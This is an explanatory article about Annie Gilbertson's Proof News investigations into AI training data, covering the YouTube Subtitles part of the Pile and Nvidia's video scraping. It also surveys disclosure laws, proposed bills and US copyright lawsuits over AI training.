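# Annie Gilbertson's reporting on consent, compensation and transparency in AI training data

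## What did Gilbertson report, and how did she establish it?

Annie Gilbertson is an investigative journalist who writes mainly about large technology companies. She spent nearly a decade in public radio, then worked at The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, where she reported on predictive policing software and banned goods on Amazon. Proof News, a nonprofit newsroom that the journalist Julia Angwin launched in 2024, now lists her as its managing editor. Nieman Lab reported that Proof News launched with a staff of six. Since relaunching in 2026, it has focused on the social effects of AI.

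Gilbertson co-wrote two investigations of AI training data for Proof News in 2024. In July, she and Alex Reisner, a Proof contributor, reported that Apple, Anthropic, Nvidia and other companies had trained AI models on a collection that included the subtitles of 173,536 YouTube videos. In August, she and Rina Palta, Proof's data editor, used leaked messages to describe how Nvidia was downloading video in bulk for a model of its own. The series page lists only these two articles and a search tool that Reisner built.

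Training data is the text, images, sound or video from which an AI model learns. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, learns by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous amount of writing. Developers get much of that writing by scraping, or copying material from websites in bulk with automated tools. Most keep their sources secret, partly because better data makes better models and partly because disclosure has led to lawsuits.

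### The Pile and YouTube Subtitles

The July investigation concerned the Pile, a public set of text datasets for training language models that the nonprofit EleutherAI released in 2020. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) put its size at 825 GiB (a GiB is about 7 percent more than a gigabyte) and described its 22 parts. The parts include English Wikipedia, US court opinions, European Parliament proceedings, Enron employees' emails, and Books3, a set of pirated books that Reisner had already reported on.

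YouTube Subtitles is one of the smaller parts of the Pile. EleutherAI took many of the Pile's parts from other people, but it made this one itself. Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022) wrote in *Datasheet for the Pile* that the group scraped the subtitles directly from YouTube and collected all the Pile's data between June and September 2020. Its members did the work unpaid, in their own time. They took subtitles that video owners or volunteers had written. The dataset has no picture or sound. Many entries include translations into languages such as Japanese, German and Arabic.

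Sid Black, a founder of EleutherAI, wrote the script that gathered the subtitles. He gave it 495 search terms, including "cake recipe," "quantum chromodynamics," "Ben Shapiro" and "flat earth." For the videos it found, the script requested subtitles from YouTube the way a viewer's browser does. Black relied on code that the programmer Jonas Depoix had written as a university student and put on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. YouTube's terms of service forbid accessing videos by "automated means."

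Gao and colleagues disclosed this. They assessed whether each part of the Pile was publicly available, had been collected in line with its source site's terms, and was used with its authors' consent. They marked YouTube Subtitles as meeting only the first criterion. They still defended including it, partly because particular files in the Pile were so hard to identify that they thought using them added little harm. Gilbertson and Reisner set out to make those files easy to identify.

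### The July 2024 investigation

Proof News copublished *Apple, Nvidia, Anthropic Used Thousands of Swiped YouTube Videos to Train AI* with Wired on July 16, 2024. The reporters had to find out whose videos the dataset contained and then which companies had trained on it, and they used quite different evidence for each question.

Every YouTube video has an ID, a short string of characters that also appears in its web address. To identify the videos, Proof News took the IDs from the YouTube Subtitles dataset and submitted them to YouTube's public developer tool, which programmers can use to request information about videos. The tool returned each video's title, channel and category, so the reporters could sort the dataset by channel and contact the people whose work was in it.

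The subtitles came from more than 48,000 channels, with an average of fewer than four videos per channel, but the number varied widely. Crash Course, an educational channel, had 871 videos in the dataset, the gaming channel Jacksepticeye had 377, and a channel featuring a talking parrot had 146. MrBeast, with 289 million subscribers, had two. The dataset also included subtitles from Khan Academy, MIT, Harvard, the BBC, NPR and The Wall Street Journal. More than 12,000 of the videos, about 7 percent, have since been deleted from YouTube. At least one creator had erased their whole online presence, but their subtitles remained in the dataset.

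This half of the work is very reliable, because anyone with a copy of the dataset can check whether a video's ID is in it. Proof's count also agrees closely with EleutherAI's own. Biderman and colleagues reported 173,651 subtitle documents, 115 more than Proof's total. Proof did not explain the difference, which is less than a tenth of one percent.

Proof put the dataset at 489 million words, or about 2,800 words per video. That overstates how much people said in the average video, because an entry with translations repeats the same speech in several languages. Proof also gave a file size of 5.7 gigabytes, while Gao and colleagues gave 3.73 GiB, or about 4 gigabytes. Neither source explains the difference, but it may come from how the files store characters such as Japanese or Arabic, which can change their size a good deal.

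YouTube Subtitles makes up 0.45 percent of the Pile, according to Gao and colleagues. They weighted the collection so that the subtitles appear twice in each full pass, which raises their share of the training text to 0.60 percent. Proof reported a larger file size, which would make the share about 0.64 percent before any weighting. By any of these measures, the subtitles were a very small part of the Pile. That may not matter to a creator whose scripts are in the dataset, but it limits what anyone can say about how much the subtitles improved a particular model, which Proof did not try to measure.

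Reisner's search tool let creators look up their own channels and videos. Proof warned that it would sometimes fail to find a channel or video that was in the dataset. An empty result therefore does not prove that a creator's work was absent from the dataset.

### From the Pile to the companies

In an interview two weeks later, Marketplace's *For data-hungry tech companies, YouTube is a gold mine* (2024), Gilbertson described how she and Reisner identified who had trained on the dataset. They searched research papers and GitHub posts for any mention of YouTube Subtitles or of the Pile as a whole. Apple, Nvidia, Salesforce, Bloomberg, Databricks and Anthropic had all written in their own publications that they had trained models on the Pile.

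Apple disclosed directly that it had trained models on the Pile, but not how much of that data was subtitles. In April 2024 it released a small family of language models called OpenELM. *OpenELM* (Mehta, Sekhavat and colleagues, 2024) lists every dataset used and the number of tokens from each (a token is a word or part of a word). The Pile, with duplicates removed, supplied 207 billion tokens out of about 1.8 trillion, or between 11 and 12 percent. The paper does not break the Pile down further. If the subtitles kept their usual share of it, they came to roughly one billion tokens, or about 0.05 percent of the training data. This estimate is rough because removing duplicates would have changed the proportions.

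The companies themselves had thus said that they used the Pile, and the reporters inferred that they used the subtitles. That inference is safe for a company that trained on the whole collection, but several developers trained on only parts of it. Biderman and colleagues named papers describing models trained on a selection from the Pile, and listed none of these under YouTube Subtitles. A bare statement that a company "used the Pile" is therefore good but not conclusive evidence that it used the subtitles.

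Proof publishes a list of "ingredients" with its investigations: the hypothesis, sample size, techniques, key findings and limitations. Angwin also interviewed Gilbertson about the reporting in Proof News' *How We Investigated the YouTube videos Swiped to Train AI*, the first in a series built around that format. The limitation listed with the July article was that AI companies seldom disclose their training data, so Proof could not name every company that had used this dataset. The method could not catch a developer that trained on the Pile and published nothing about it, so the most open companies ran the greatest risk of exposure.

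### The replies

Anthropic confirmed that it had used the Pile to train Claude, its AI assistant. Its spokesperson, Jennifer Martinez, said, correctly, that the Pile contains only "a very small subset of YouTube subtitles." She also argued that YouTube's terms cover direct use of the platform, which is different from using a dataset compiled by someone else. She referred Proof to the Pile's authors about possible breaches of those terms. EleutherAI did not respond to Proof's questions.

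Salesforce also confirmed that it had trained a model on the dataset. Caiming Xiong, its vice president of AI research, said that the company had built the model for academic and research purposes, and stressed that the dataset was publicly available. Salesforce released the model publicly in 2022, and people had downloaded it at least 86,000 times by the time of the article. Nvidia declined to comment. Apple, Databricks and Bloomberg did not respond. A spokesperson for Google, which owns YouTube, said that the company had acted against unauthorized scraping over the years, but did not answer questions about other companies' use of the material.

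Later the same week, Apple told 9to5Mac, a site that covers the company, that it had made OpenELM only for research and had no plans for new versions. It also said the model powered none of its AI features, including Apple Intelligence, the set of features it had recently announced for its phones and computers. AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence wasn't trained on stolen YouTube videos* reported the same position and said Apple acknowledged having used the Pile for OpenELM.

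Apple's statement does not contradict the finding, because Gilbertson and Reisner had named only OpenELM. They had also noted that OpenELM came out a few weeks before Apple announced new AI features for iPhones and MacBooks. Readers might well have concluded from this that the subtitles helped build those features, but Apple says they did not.

### Was any of this new?

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes a widely read blog about language models, thought the story was "nothing new." The Pile was four years old by then, and developers had trained on it since before most people had heard of language models. He also corrected one creator's complaint that EleutherAI had sold the data to Apple and Nvidia, since EleutherAI had always given it away. He did find the strength of the reaction notable. Four years earlier, he wrote, hardly anyone would have paid attention to researchers sharing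 170,000 sets of subtitles.

Gilbertson's comments to Marketplace on July 30 answer Willison's point, though she was not replying to him. She agreed that people already knew the dataset had been used to train AI, but said "nobody had cracked it open and really reported on what was in there."

As far as the record shows, both of them are right. By early 2021, a paper had set out in a table that YouTube Subtitles existed, how Black had collected it and that consent was lacking. Apple had reported its use of the Pile in its own paper. But a specialist could read both papers and still not know that Crash Course appeared in the dataset 871 times. The producers of Crash Course, who had no reason to read papers on language modeling, did not know either. None of the creators who spoke to Proof had been aware that their videos were in the dataset. The investigation added the names and a way for people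 to look for their own.

### The Nvidia investigation

Three weeks later, the reporting moved from subtitles to the videos themselves. On August 5, 2024, 404 Media published Samantha Cole's *Leaked Documents Show Nvidia Scraping ‘A Human Lifetime’ of Videos Per Day*, which drew on internal Nvidia emails, documents and messages from the workplace chat service Slack. Gilbertson and Palta had also seen Slack messages and emails. In their Proof News article, *Nvidia Scrapes YouTube, Eyes Netflix, Discovery to Train New Video Model*, they credit 404 Media with reporting the material first.

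Gilbertson and Palta had no dataset to query this time, so they read a large number of messages to find out whether Nvidia had permission to use the videos and what it planned to do with them. They also spoke to a person familiar with the project, who asked not to be named for fear of professional consequences.

The messages describe Nvidia's response to Sora, a model OpenAI announced in February 2024 that generates video from a written description. "We need one Sora like model," wrote Sanja Fidler, Nvidia's vice president of AI research, and within days the company had assigned more than a hundred people to the project, known internally as Cosmos. Staff downloaded datasets of video that others had already scraped, and they scraped more themselves, mostly from YouTube. By May they had built a system that could obtain and prepare 80 years of video every day. Ming-Yu Liu, a vice president of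 research, called it "a video data factory" in an email that reached Jensen Huang, the chief executive, who replied, "Great update."

Eighty years of video is about 700,000 hours, so the system was taking in roughly 29,000 hours of footage every hour. Traffic on that scale is easy to notice, and employees worried that YouTube would block their IP address, the number that identifies a computer on the internet. One employee had found that they could get around the problem by restarting a virtual machine, a software-based computer rented from Amazon's cloud service. TechSpot, summarizing 404 Media's report, put the number of these machines at 20 to 30. Willison (2024), also working from that report, described a free download program called yt-dlp running behind a rotating set of Amazon IP addresses. Three owners of YouTube channels sued Nvidia in November 2025, alleging that it got past YouTube's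 protective measures, and cited 404 Media's article, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Faces Class Action Over Scraping YouTube to Train AI* (2025).

Some employees raised doubts at the time about copyright and authorization, and one asked whether the team had legal approval to download from YouTube. "This is an executive decision," Liu answered. "We have an umbrella approval for all of the data." This is strong evidence that managers heard the question and told people to carry on, but weaker evidence about the approval itself, because Liu did not say who had given it or whether a lawyer had looked at it.

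Managers also told the staff that the videos were for research. Proof's unnamed source thought this was an excuse to avoid paying for licensed data, and called it "weird and not ethical." The messages tend to support the source's view. They describe Cosmos as a foundation model, a general model that a company can adapt for many uses, and the people on the project came from Nvidia's self-driving car, robotics and digital human teams. When a colleague raised Hollywood's sensitivity about AI, Liu replied that the work would "lead to zero publications" and so would cause no bad feeling. Research can be private, but most people wouldn't use the word for a project with no papers planned and several products in view.

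Nvidia told Proof that it was "in full compliance with the letter and the spirit of copyright law." Its spokesperson argued that copyright protects particular expressions but leaves facts and ideas free for anyone to learn. She also argued that training a model is fair use, the US rule that allows some copying of protected work without permission. The spokesperson did not directly answer a question about how the research label fitted with the references to commercial products. Nvidia did not deny the downloading in the statement that Proof quoted.

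Proof's headline names Netflix and Discovery, and Nvidia employees discussed how to pull video from both. Liu asked, "Should we download the whole Netflix too?" But Gilbertson and Palta reported that they found no sign in the documents that Nvidia had taken anything from either service. A former employee told 404 Media that the company had asked staff to scrape Netflix, which is compatible with Proof's finding because staff may not have acted on the request. TechSpot dropped this distinction when it retold the story, writing that Nvidia had been downloading videos from Netflix.

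Proof acknowledged much the same in the limitations printed with the article. It did not know whether Nvidia had obtained video from anywhere beyond YouTube and a handful of datasets mentioned in the messages, and Nvidia had not responded directly to its questions. Proof also withheld the number of messages it had read, to protect its source. That is a reasonable precaution, but it means readers cannot judge how complete the leak was or who selected the messages, whereas anyone with the Pile can check the July findings. 404 Media's report gives some independent support, but how much depends on whether the two newsrooms had the same source, which neither has disclosed.

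## How can outsiders learn what an AI model was trained on?

Gilbertson told Marketplace that AI companies keep their training data secret because of competition and the fear of lawsuits. OpenAI also cited competition when it launched GPT-4 in 2023 and withheld details of its dataset, but its other stated reason was safety. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, in *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), quoted OpenAI's explanation and a 2023 finding that many companies do not document their training data even internally, for fear of discovering personal information or copyrighted work. If that finding is right, some developers could not fully describe their training data even if they wanted to.

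Outsiders therefore depend on datasets that someone has made public, on leaks, on lawsuits, and on the few disclosures that the law requires.

### Public datasets

Alex Reisner, who worked with Gilbertson on the July 2024 investigation, has published most of his reporting on training data in The Atlantic, where he is a staff writer and founded the AI Watchdog project. He usually finds a dataset that AI developers share among themselves, identifies whose work it contains, and publishes a search tool.

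The series began in August 2023 with an article on Books3, the part of the Pile made of more than 180,000 pirated books. Reisner describes the article as the first investigation to reveal that developers were training language models on pirated books. In November 2024 he reported that companies including Apple and Anthropic had trained AI systems on dialogue from films and television shows.

Reisner reported on YouTube again in September 2025, covering datasets of more than 15 million videos, over 85 times the number in YouTube Subtitles. The developers wanted the footage itself, to train products that generate video. He reported that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, Runway, ByteDance, Snap and Tencent had downloaded videos.

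In November 2025, Reisner reported that Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies web pages in bulk and gives the copies away, had scraped millions of paywalled news articles, lied to publishers about this, and taken donations from AI companies. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's 2025 report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, Common Crawl claimed to have supplied 82 percent of the raw tokens used to train GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT.

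Reisner's June 2026 article covered four datasets of songs. One has 12 million tracks, another 9 million, and the other two more than 100,000 each, according to an extract in Currier's *The Millions of Songs Mashed Into AI-Generated Music* (2026). Reisner found them through research papers and sites where developers share data. Interspace Music reported in *The Atlantic Launches AI Watchdog Tool to Check Songs in Training Data* (2026) that Google and Stability have used these datasets.

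The Atlantic warns users of its search tool that a listed song was not necessarily used for training, and that an unlisted song may be in another dataset. A listed song may go unused because developers set some data aside for testing and usually filter data before training on it. The Copyright Office describes one image collection whose makers discarded 90 percent of the 50 billion pictures and captions they started with. A search result therefore proves that someone copied a work into a dataset, but connecting the work to a company takes further evidence, usually the company's own account of what it trained on.

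A model's output can sometimes provide that evidence. If a chatbot repeats a long passage word for word, the passage was almost certainly in its training data, though it may have come from another website that quoted it. But the absence of such output shows very little. Researchers cited by the Copyright Office found that GPT-J, a language model trained on the Pile, had memorized at least 1 percent of it. At a similar rate, most people whose work is in a dataset could question the model for days without getting their own words back.

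### Leaks and insiders

Leaks can expose material that no one has released publicly. In April 2024, three months before Gilbertson and Reisner's investigation, The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Google had transcribed YouTube videos to get text for their models. Its account of Google's actions came from five people with knowledge of the company's practices. The newspaper also obtained recordings of meetings at Meta, where managers, lawyers and engineers discussed buying the publisher Simon & Schuster for its books. They also discussed gathering copyrighted material from the internet, even if that led to lawsuits, because negotiating licenses would take too long.

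This was broader than Proof's July finding because it concerned two of the largest AI developers, neither of which Proof had connected to YouTube Subtitles. However, it could not help an individual creator much, because five insiders can establish that Google transcribed videos but are unlikely to remember whose videos they were.

Documents can be more specific. In July 2024, 404 Media reported on the videos that Runway, which makes video-generating models, had collected from YouTube. The Copyright Office cites the report to show that Runway apparently wanted footage of very particular things, including people "hitting a pinata" and "jaywalking." Someone had labeled one channel "THE HOLY GRAIL OF CAR CINEMATICS SO FAR." That channel's owner would have strong reason to think Runway wanted the videos, but would still need to know what went into the finished model.

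Even people in the industry may have to guess from a model's output what a competitor trained it on, as outsiders do. In the Nvidia messages that Proof News obtained, employees discussed "strong indications" that OpenAI had trained Sora on blockbuster films. Their evidence was that Sora's images looked like a mixture of creatures from *Avatar* and *The Lord of the Rings*.

### Evidence from lawsuits

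A US lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents and its employees to answer questions under oath. Two cases brought by authors, Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta, produced detailed accounts of how companies had acquired books. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarized both cases in *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026).

Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites in 2021 and 2022. In 2024 it switched to buying millions of printed books, cutting them up and scanning them. It did not train on every book, and kept some only for possible future use. Meta first tried to license books from publishers. When that proved harder than expected, it turned to online collections of pirated books, with the approval of its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

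Court records are the best evidence available about any of these companies, because they cover what the companies took, what they used and who approved it. The court in the Anthropic case could separate the books the company trained on from those it only stored, which someone searching a public dataset cannot do.

Evidence from a lawsuit is also by far the most expensive kind to get. The Judiciary Committee wrote that suing is the only way for copyright holders to learn whether a developer trained on a specific work, and that many artists could not consider it. The committee is right about any developer that has published nothing, but in other cases Reisner's tools or a company's own papers can sometimes provide an answer.

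The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group that works on technology, sees less of a problem. EFF (2026) counted more than 100 US copyright lawsuits against AI companies and argued that uncertainty about training data had not been a meaningful barrier to bringing them. That argument is reasonable for the people who sued, but the count leaves out anyone who didn't sue because they could not afford a lawyer or did not know they had a claim.

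### What developers must now disclose

California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers to post documentation on their websites that includes a "high-level summary" of their training datasets (California Legislature, 2024). The law applies to generative AI systems, free or paid, that were released since the start of 2022 and that people in California can use. The documentation must cover the data's sources, the types of content and any modifications, according to *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Developers must also state whether the datasets include copyrighted work.

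The law does not define "high-level," and Parker, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring, notes that it has no compliance mechanism. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in court, arguing that it was unconstitutionally vague and threatened trade secrets. According to the encyclopedia entry *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*, commentators at the Institute for Law & AI thought OpenAI and Anthropic had weakened the trade-secrets argument by complying with the law.

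OpenAI and Anthropic complied with the law in different ways. The law firm Goodwin (2026) described OpenAI's statement as a short summary touching on each of the law's 12 categories of information, and Anthropic's as more structured. Goodwin expected many other developers to follow their example.

A YouTuber who wants to know whether OpenAI trained on her videos can learn from the copyright entry in the company's statement whether the data included any protected work. An entry on sources could, at best, show that some of the data came from YouTube. To find out about her own channel, she would need a list of video IDs, like the one Proof extracted from YouTube Subtitles, but a high-level summary does not have to include one. If a developer named a public dataset, she could search it herself.

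The European Union's AI Act similarly requires providers of general-purpose models, which developers can adapt to many tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. The European Commission's template, issued in July 2025, asks them to name large public datasets and list the web domains from which they scraped the most material. This is more useful than saying only that the data came from the internet, but the YouTuber would at most find youtube.com on the list and still not know whether their own videos were used.

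### Bills that would give creators an answer

AB 412, a California bill by Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have let copyright owners ask developers directly about their training data. Its sponsors included the Concept Art Association and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA. The May 28, 2026 version required developers to document in advance the registered works they knew they had trained on, and to make reasonable efforts to identify any others.

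EFF told legislators on June 1 that this was impossible. The US Copyright Office has no system for mass automated searches of its records. The office often registers photographs, newspapers and magazines in groups, with little information about each item. An owner may also register a work after the developer has checked. A single website can hold millions of posts and pictures without any reliable sign of who owns them. EFF also thought the cost would fall hardest on small and independent developers, since large companies could afford to try.

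Bauer-Kahan replied that witnesses at a legislative hearing had explained how to check whether a large dataset contained particular material. The Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, said programmers had been matching text, images, sound and video for about 30 years using digital fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a file's content. It added that any developer with ordinary record-keeping would already know what data it had.

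Both sides had a point, but about different tasks. Checking whether a dataset contains a file is much easier than finding the owner of every file in it. The privacy committee's amendments largely reflected this difference by dropping the duty to document works in advance. The last version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025) had the owner start by sending the developer proof of identity and the works' registration numbers. The developer then had 30 days to search its datasets and records and return a list of matches. An owner who got no answer could sue for $1,000 or more per violation, with each late day counting as a new violation, but first had to give the developer 30 days' notice to fix the problem.

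These changes removed most of EFF's argument about feasibility, but some practical problems remained. Developers clean and convert data before training, and the Copyright Office notes that they sometimes strip out the names of authors and owners. The bill also did not require owners to send a copy of their work in a form suitable for training, so a developer might have had to search for a work without a usable copy to compare against. YouTube videos should be among the easier cases, because a developer that had kept the video IDs could have looked them up much as Proof did.

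Most YouTubers might still have gained little. Apart from some old sound recordings, the bill covered only work registered with the Copyright Office, and US creators own the copyright in a video as soon as they make it, without registering it. An answer also would not have brought them any money by itself. Bauer-Kahan said, in remarks recorded by CalMatters, that the bill did not require developers to pay owners and did not change copyright law.

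The Assembly passed AB 412 by 45 votes to 16, but a Senate committee held it on August 13, 2026. The session has since ended, so supporters will need to introduce a new bill.

The TRAIN Act, a federal bill, would let copyright owners use subpoenas, which are formal orders to produce records, to learn whether an AI developer trained on their work. Two senators from each party introduced it in July 2025. They argue that owners have no reliable way to confirm such use, according to a summary of Senator Peter Welch's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act of 2025* (2025). An owner would swear to a reasonable belief that a developer had trained on their work, and a court clerk would have to issue the subpoena if the paperwork was in order. If the developer failed to comply, courts would presume that it had copied the work unless it could prove otherwise,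 according to Congress.wiki's *TRAIN Act*.

A creator would therefore need some grounds for suspicion before asking. A result from one of Reisner's search tools might well be enough, but a creator whose work went into a private dataset would have much less evidence to support a sworn statement. The records would also be confidential, so what one owner learned would not help other owners.

The Senate bill has not advanced since it was referred to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. The latest action Modern Action lists for the House version is also a committee referral. Giella (2026), in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*, included the TRAIN Act among the copyright proposals under consideration as the new Congress approached. If the TRAIN Act has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to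 reintroduce it.

### Did the reporting influence these proposals?

According to AGORA, AB 2013 was proposed on January 31, 2024, more than five months before Gilbertson's first article on training data, so it cannot have begun as a response to her work. California enacted it that September, after both of her investigations had appeared, but the timing alone does not show that they persuaded any legislators to vote for it.

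The two Senate committee analyses of AB 412 do not cite Proof News. The privacy committee instead quoted The New York Times's April 2024 report at length. The Copyright Office's account of how developers acquire data cites 404 Media's Nvidia story and the Pile's own paper as examples of downloading from YouTube, so the Nvidia leak reached federal policymakers through 404 Media rather than Proof. On this evidence, Gilbertson's reporting coincided with the calls for disclosure but did not cause them.

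### Does exposure discourage openness?

Proof relied on what companies had published about their use of the Pile, so it could identify only those that had disclosed it. Apple got bad publicity because it was open about what OpenELM was trained on, and a cautious company might conclude that disclosing less is safer.

At least one executive, Nvidia's Ming-Yu Liu, was plainly already treating silence as protection against criticism when he assured a colleague that the company's video project would lead to "zero publications." But he was responding to worries about Hollywood, and nothing in the exchange suggests that earlier reporting on training data had made Nvidia more secretive.

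In *The Common Pile v0.1*, its 2025 announcement of a successor to the Pile, EleutherAI wrote that dozens of lawsuits had "not meaningfully changed data sourcing practices" but had drastically reduced what companies disclosed. It contrasted models released between 2020 and 2022 with those from 2023 onward, and noted that even OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind used to publish a substantial amount about their data. Researchers at some companies had told EleutherAI that they could not release their work specifically because of lawsuits.

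EleutherAI published the Pile and took much of the criticism for it, so it has a stake in this argument. Its account of what researchers said is still useful because they were describing their own employers' decisions. The claim that sourcing did not change is harder to accept without qualification, since Anthropic moved from pirated books to purchased ones, although the court record does not establish that lawsuits prompted the move.

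Journalism probably did less than litigation to make developers secretive. OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4's data in March 2023, five months before Reisner's article on Books3 and 16 months before Gilbertson's on YouTube. Competition was also growing, and would have encouraged secrecy even if nobody had sued. Some developers have stayed open about their data. EleutherAI lists the Allen Institute for AI, Hugging Face, Zyphra and LLM360 as examples, and its own new dataset consists of text that is openly licensed or out of copyright. Publishing a list of sources is much less risky for a developer that has permission to use them.

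The argument about incentives is therefore sound, but it isn't enough reason for reporters to leave public datasets alone. If they did, creators whose work is in those datasets would know even less, and companies that publish nothing would still disclose no more. A disclosure law deals with the problem more directly because it applies to secretive developers as well as open ones. AB 412 would even have rewarded openness by exempting models trained entirely on datasets that anyone could download for free. But that exemption could have covered a model trained only on the Pile, which contained pirated books and YouTube subtitles.

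## Is it lawful to train AI on work without permission?

US courts have not settled whether training AI on work without permission is lawful in general, and the answer partly depends on how the developer got the work. Copying a YouTube video may infringe copyright, and downloading it with automated tools may breach YouTube's terms. Circumvention, which means getting past a technical lock on the video, may break a separate federal law even if the copying was legal. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026) counted 139 US copyright suits against AI companies by August 31, 2026.

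### Copyright and fair use

A developer has to copy a work to train on it, and usually makes more copies while cleaning and converting the data. Without the owner's permission, those copies infringe copyright unless they are fair use. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the market for it.

A developer might train a model on the transcript of a Crash Course history video. Crash Course wrote the script to teach viewers, while the developer uses it to teach a model to predict text. Courts call a use with a new purpose "transformative," which favors the developer, though selling the resulting product counts against the developer. Factual works get weaker protection than fiction, but the script also contains jokes and original phrasing. The developer copied every word, which courts sometimes accept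 if the new purpose requires it. The effect on the market is the hardest to judge. A student who asks a chatbot about the French Revolution may skip the video, even if the chatbot never repeats a line of it.

Nvidia was right to tell Proof News that copyright does not cover facts or ideas, and this gives its defense some support. In Sega v. Accolade (1992), a federal appeals court allowed a company to copy entire video game programs to study the parts that copyright did not protect.

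But a language model learns from the wording of a transcript as well as its facts. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected a similar argument from Meta in 2025, reasoning that people express their ideas through word order, word choice and grammar. Nvidia's project used video, where framing and lighting are also creative choices. Nvidia's argument can therefore support a fair use defense but can't replace it.

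### The New York Times lawsuit

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in federal court in Manhattan in December 2023. It alleged that they had copied millions of its articles to train their models and that the resulting chatbots competed with it by repeating or closely summarizing its journalism. Besides copyright infringement, it accused them of removing copyright notices, damaging its trademarks and competing unfairly.

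The newspaper's most striking evidence was 100 examples in which GPT-4 reproduced passages from its articles almost word for word, including one from a 2019 investigation of lending in New York's taxi industry. The examples strongly suggest that the model had trained on the articles. They also weaken the argument that training serves a new purpose, because a copy of an article can replace the original.

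OpenAI answered that training on public web pages is fair use and that word-for-word repetition was a rare bug. It accused the Times of paying someone to "hack" its products and of making tens of thousands of attempts to get these results. The newspaper had generally prompted the model with the opening of an article, which few ordinary readers would do. The results are therefore weak evidence that the chatbot often replaces a subscription, but the model could not have continued the articles so closely unless it had memorized much of them.

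Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the unfair competition claim and some claims about copyright notices in April 2025, but let the main copyright claims proceed. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026), the court planned to reach summary judgment on fair use in August 2026. Summary judgment lets a judge decide an issue without a trial. The combined suits by authors and news publishers were still pending in November, according to the Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026).

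### Two California rulings

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled in the same week of June 2025 that the AI training on books in their cases was fair use, but they disagreed about what would make such training unlawful.

In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup considered each use of the books separately. He called training "exceedingly transformative" and compared the model to a reader who learns to write by studying other writers. The authors who sued had not alleged that Claude gave its users infringing copies of their books. He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought, because each scan replaced a paper copy that the company destroyed. But he ruled that keeping pirated books in a permanent library was not fair use. The parties later settled.

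Two days later, Chhabria ruled for Meta in Kadrey v. Meta, but wrote that training on protected work without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. He said that the 13 authors suing Meta had made the wrong arguments and produced too little evidence. In *AI Copyright*, the law professor Contreras (2026) summarized the ruling as saying that such training is usually not fair use, but that Meta won because of the authors' "poor lawyering." The ruling covers only those 13 authors. Contreras also listed a trial on other issues.

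The judges disagreed most about competition from the model's output. The authors in Bartz feared a flood of competing books. Alsup thought this was no different from complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well creates competition. Chhabria called that comparison "inapt," because a person with a model can produce countless works in a tiny fraction of the time. He thought such a flood could defeat fair use even if no output copied a book. The authors in Kadrey had hardly any evidence for this theory, which is often called market dilution.

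Chhabria's approach is more promising for YouTubers, though they would still need evidence. The maker of a generic explainer video might be able to show that AI videos were drawing viewers away, but this might be harder for a personality with a loyal audience. Neither judge would accept the argument that lost fees for training licenses count as market harm. Chhabria considered it circular, because anyone who relies on fair use avoids a fee that the owner would have liked to charge.

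### The ROSS ruling

The first federal appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training decided against the developer. ROSS Intelligence had trained a legal search tool on material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service, including Westlaw's summaries of points in court opinions. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit ruled that this was not fair use, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

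The court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI. The tool answered a lawyer's question by finding existing court opinions, without writing anything new. ROSS was also building a direct rival to Westlaw. There is a stronger argument that a chatbot that writes new text serves a different purpose from the works it was trained on, and it usually competes less directly with any one source.

The ruling binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. Most of the cases discussed here are in California or New York, where judges may consider it but need not follow it.

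### YouTube's terms

YouTube's terms are a contract between YouTube and its users. As quoted in Ted Entertainment's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) against Snap, they forbid automated access except by public search engines that follow YouTube's rules, or with YouTube's written permission. They also give viewers no right to use a video independently of the service.

Anthropic told Proof that it had used the Pile, not YouTube itself. This was a good point about contract law, because downloading a file from someone who may have broken a contract does not normally bind the downloader to that contract. But it is no defense to a copyright claim, because copying from a copy can still infringe.

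Nvidia has a much weaker argument on this point because its staff downloaded videos from YouTube themselves, but a creator would still struggle to enforce YouTube's terms against it. Creators have their own agreement with YouTube, but they are not parties to Nvidia's. California law lets an outsider enforce a contract only under limited conditions. One condition is that benefiting the outsider was a motivating purpose of the parties. The YouTubers suing Snap allege that YouTube intended its terms to protect them, but they did not sue for breach of contract.

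YouTube has the clearest right to enforce its own terms, but it may not want to. The New York Times reported in April 2024 that some Google employees knew OpenAI was taking YouTube videos and did not intervene, because Google was doing something similar. A contract claim might also fail. In 2024, Judge William Alsup dismissed a suit by X, formerly Twitter, against a company that scraped public posts, ruling in part that federal copyright law overrode X's state-law claims.

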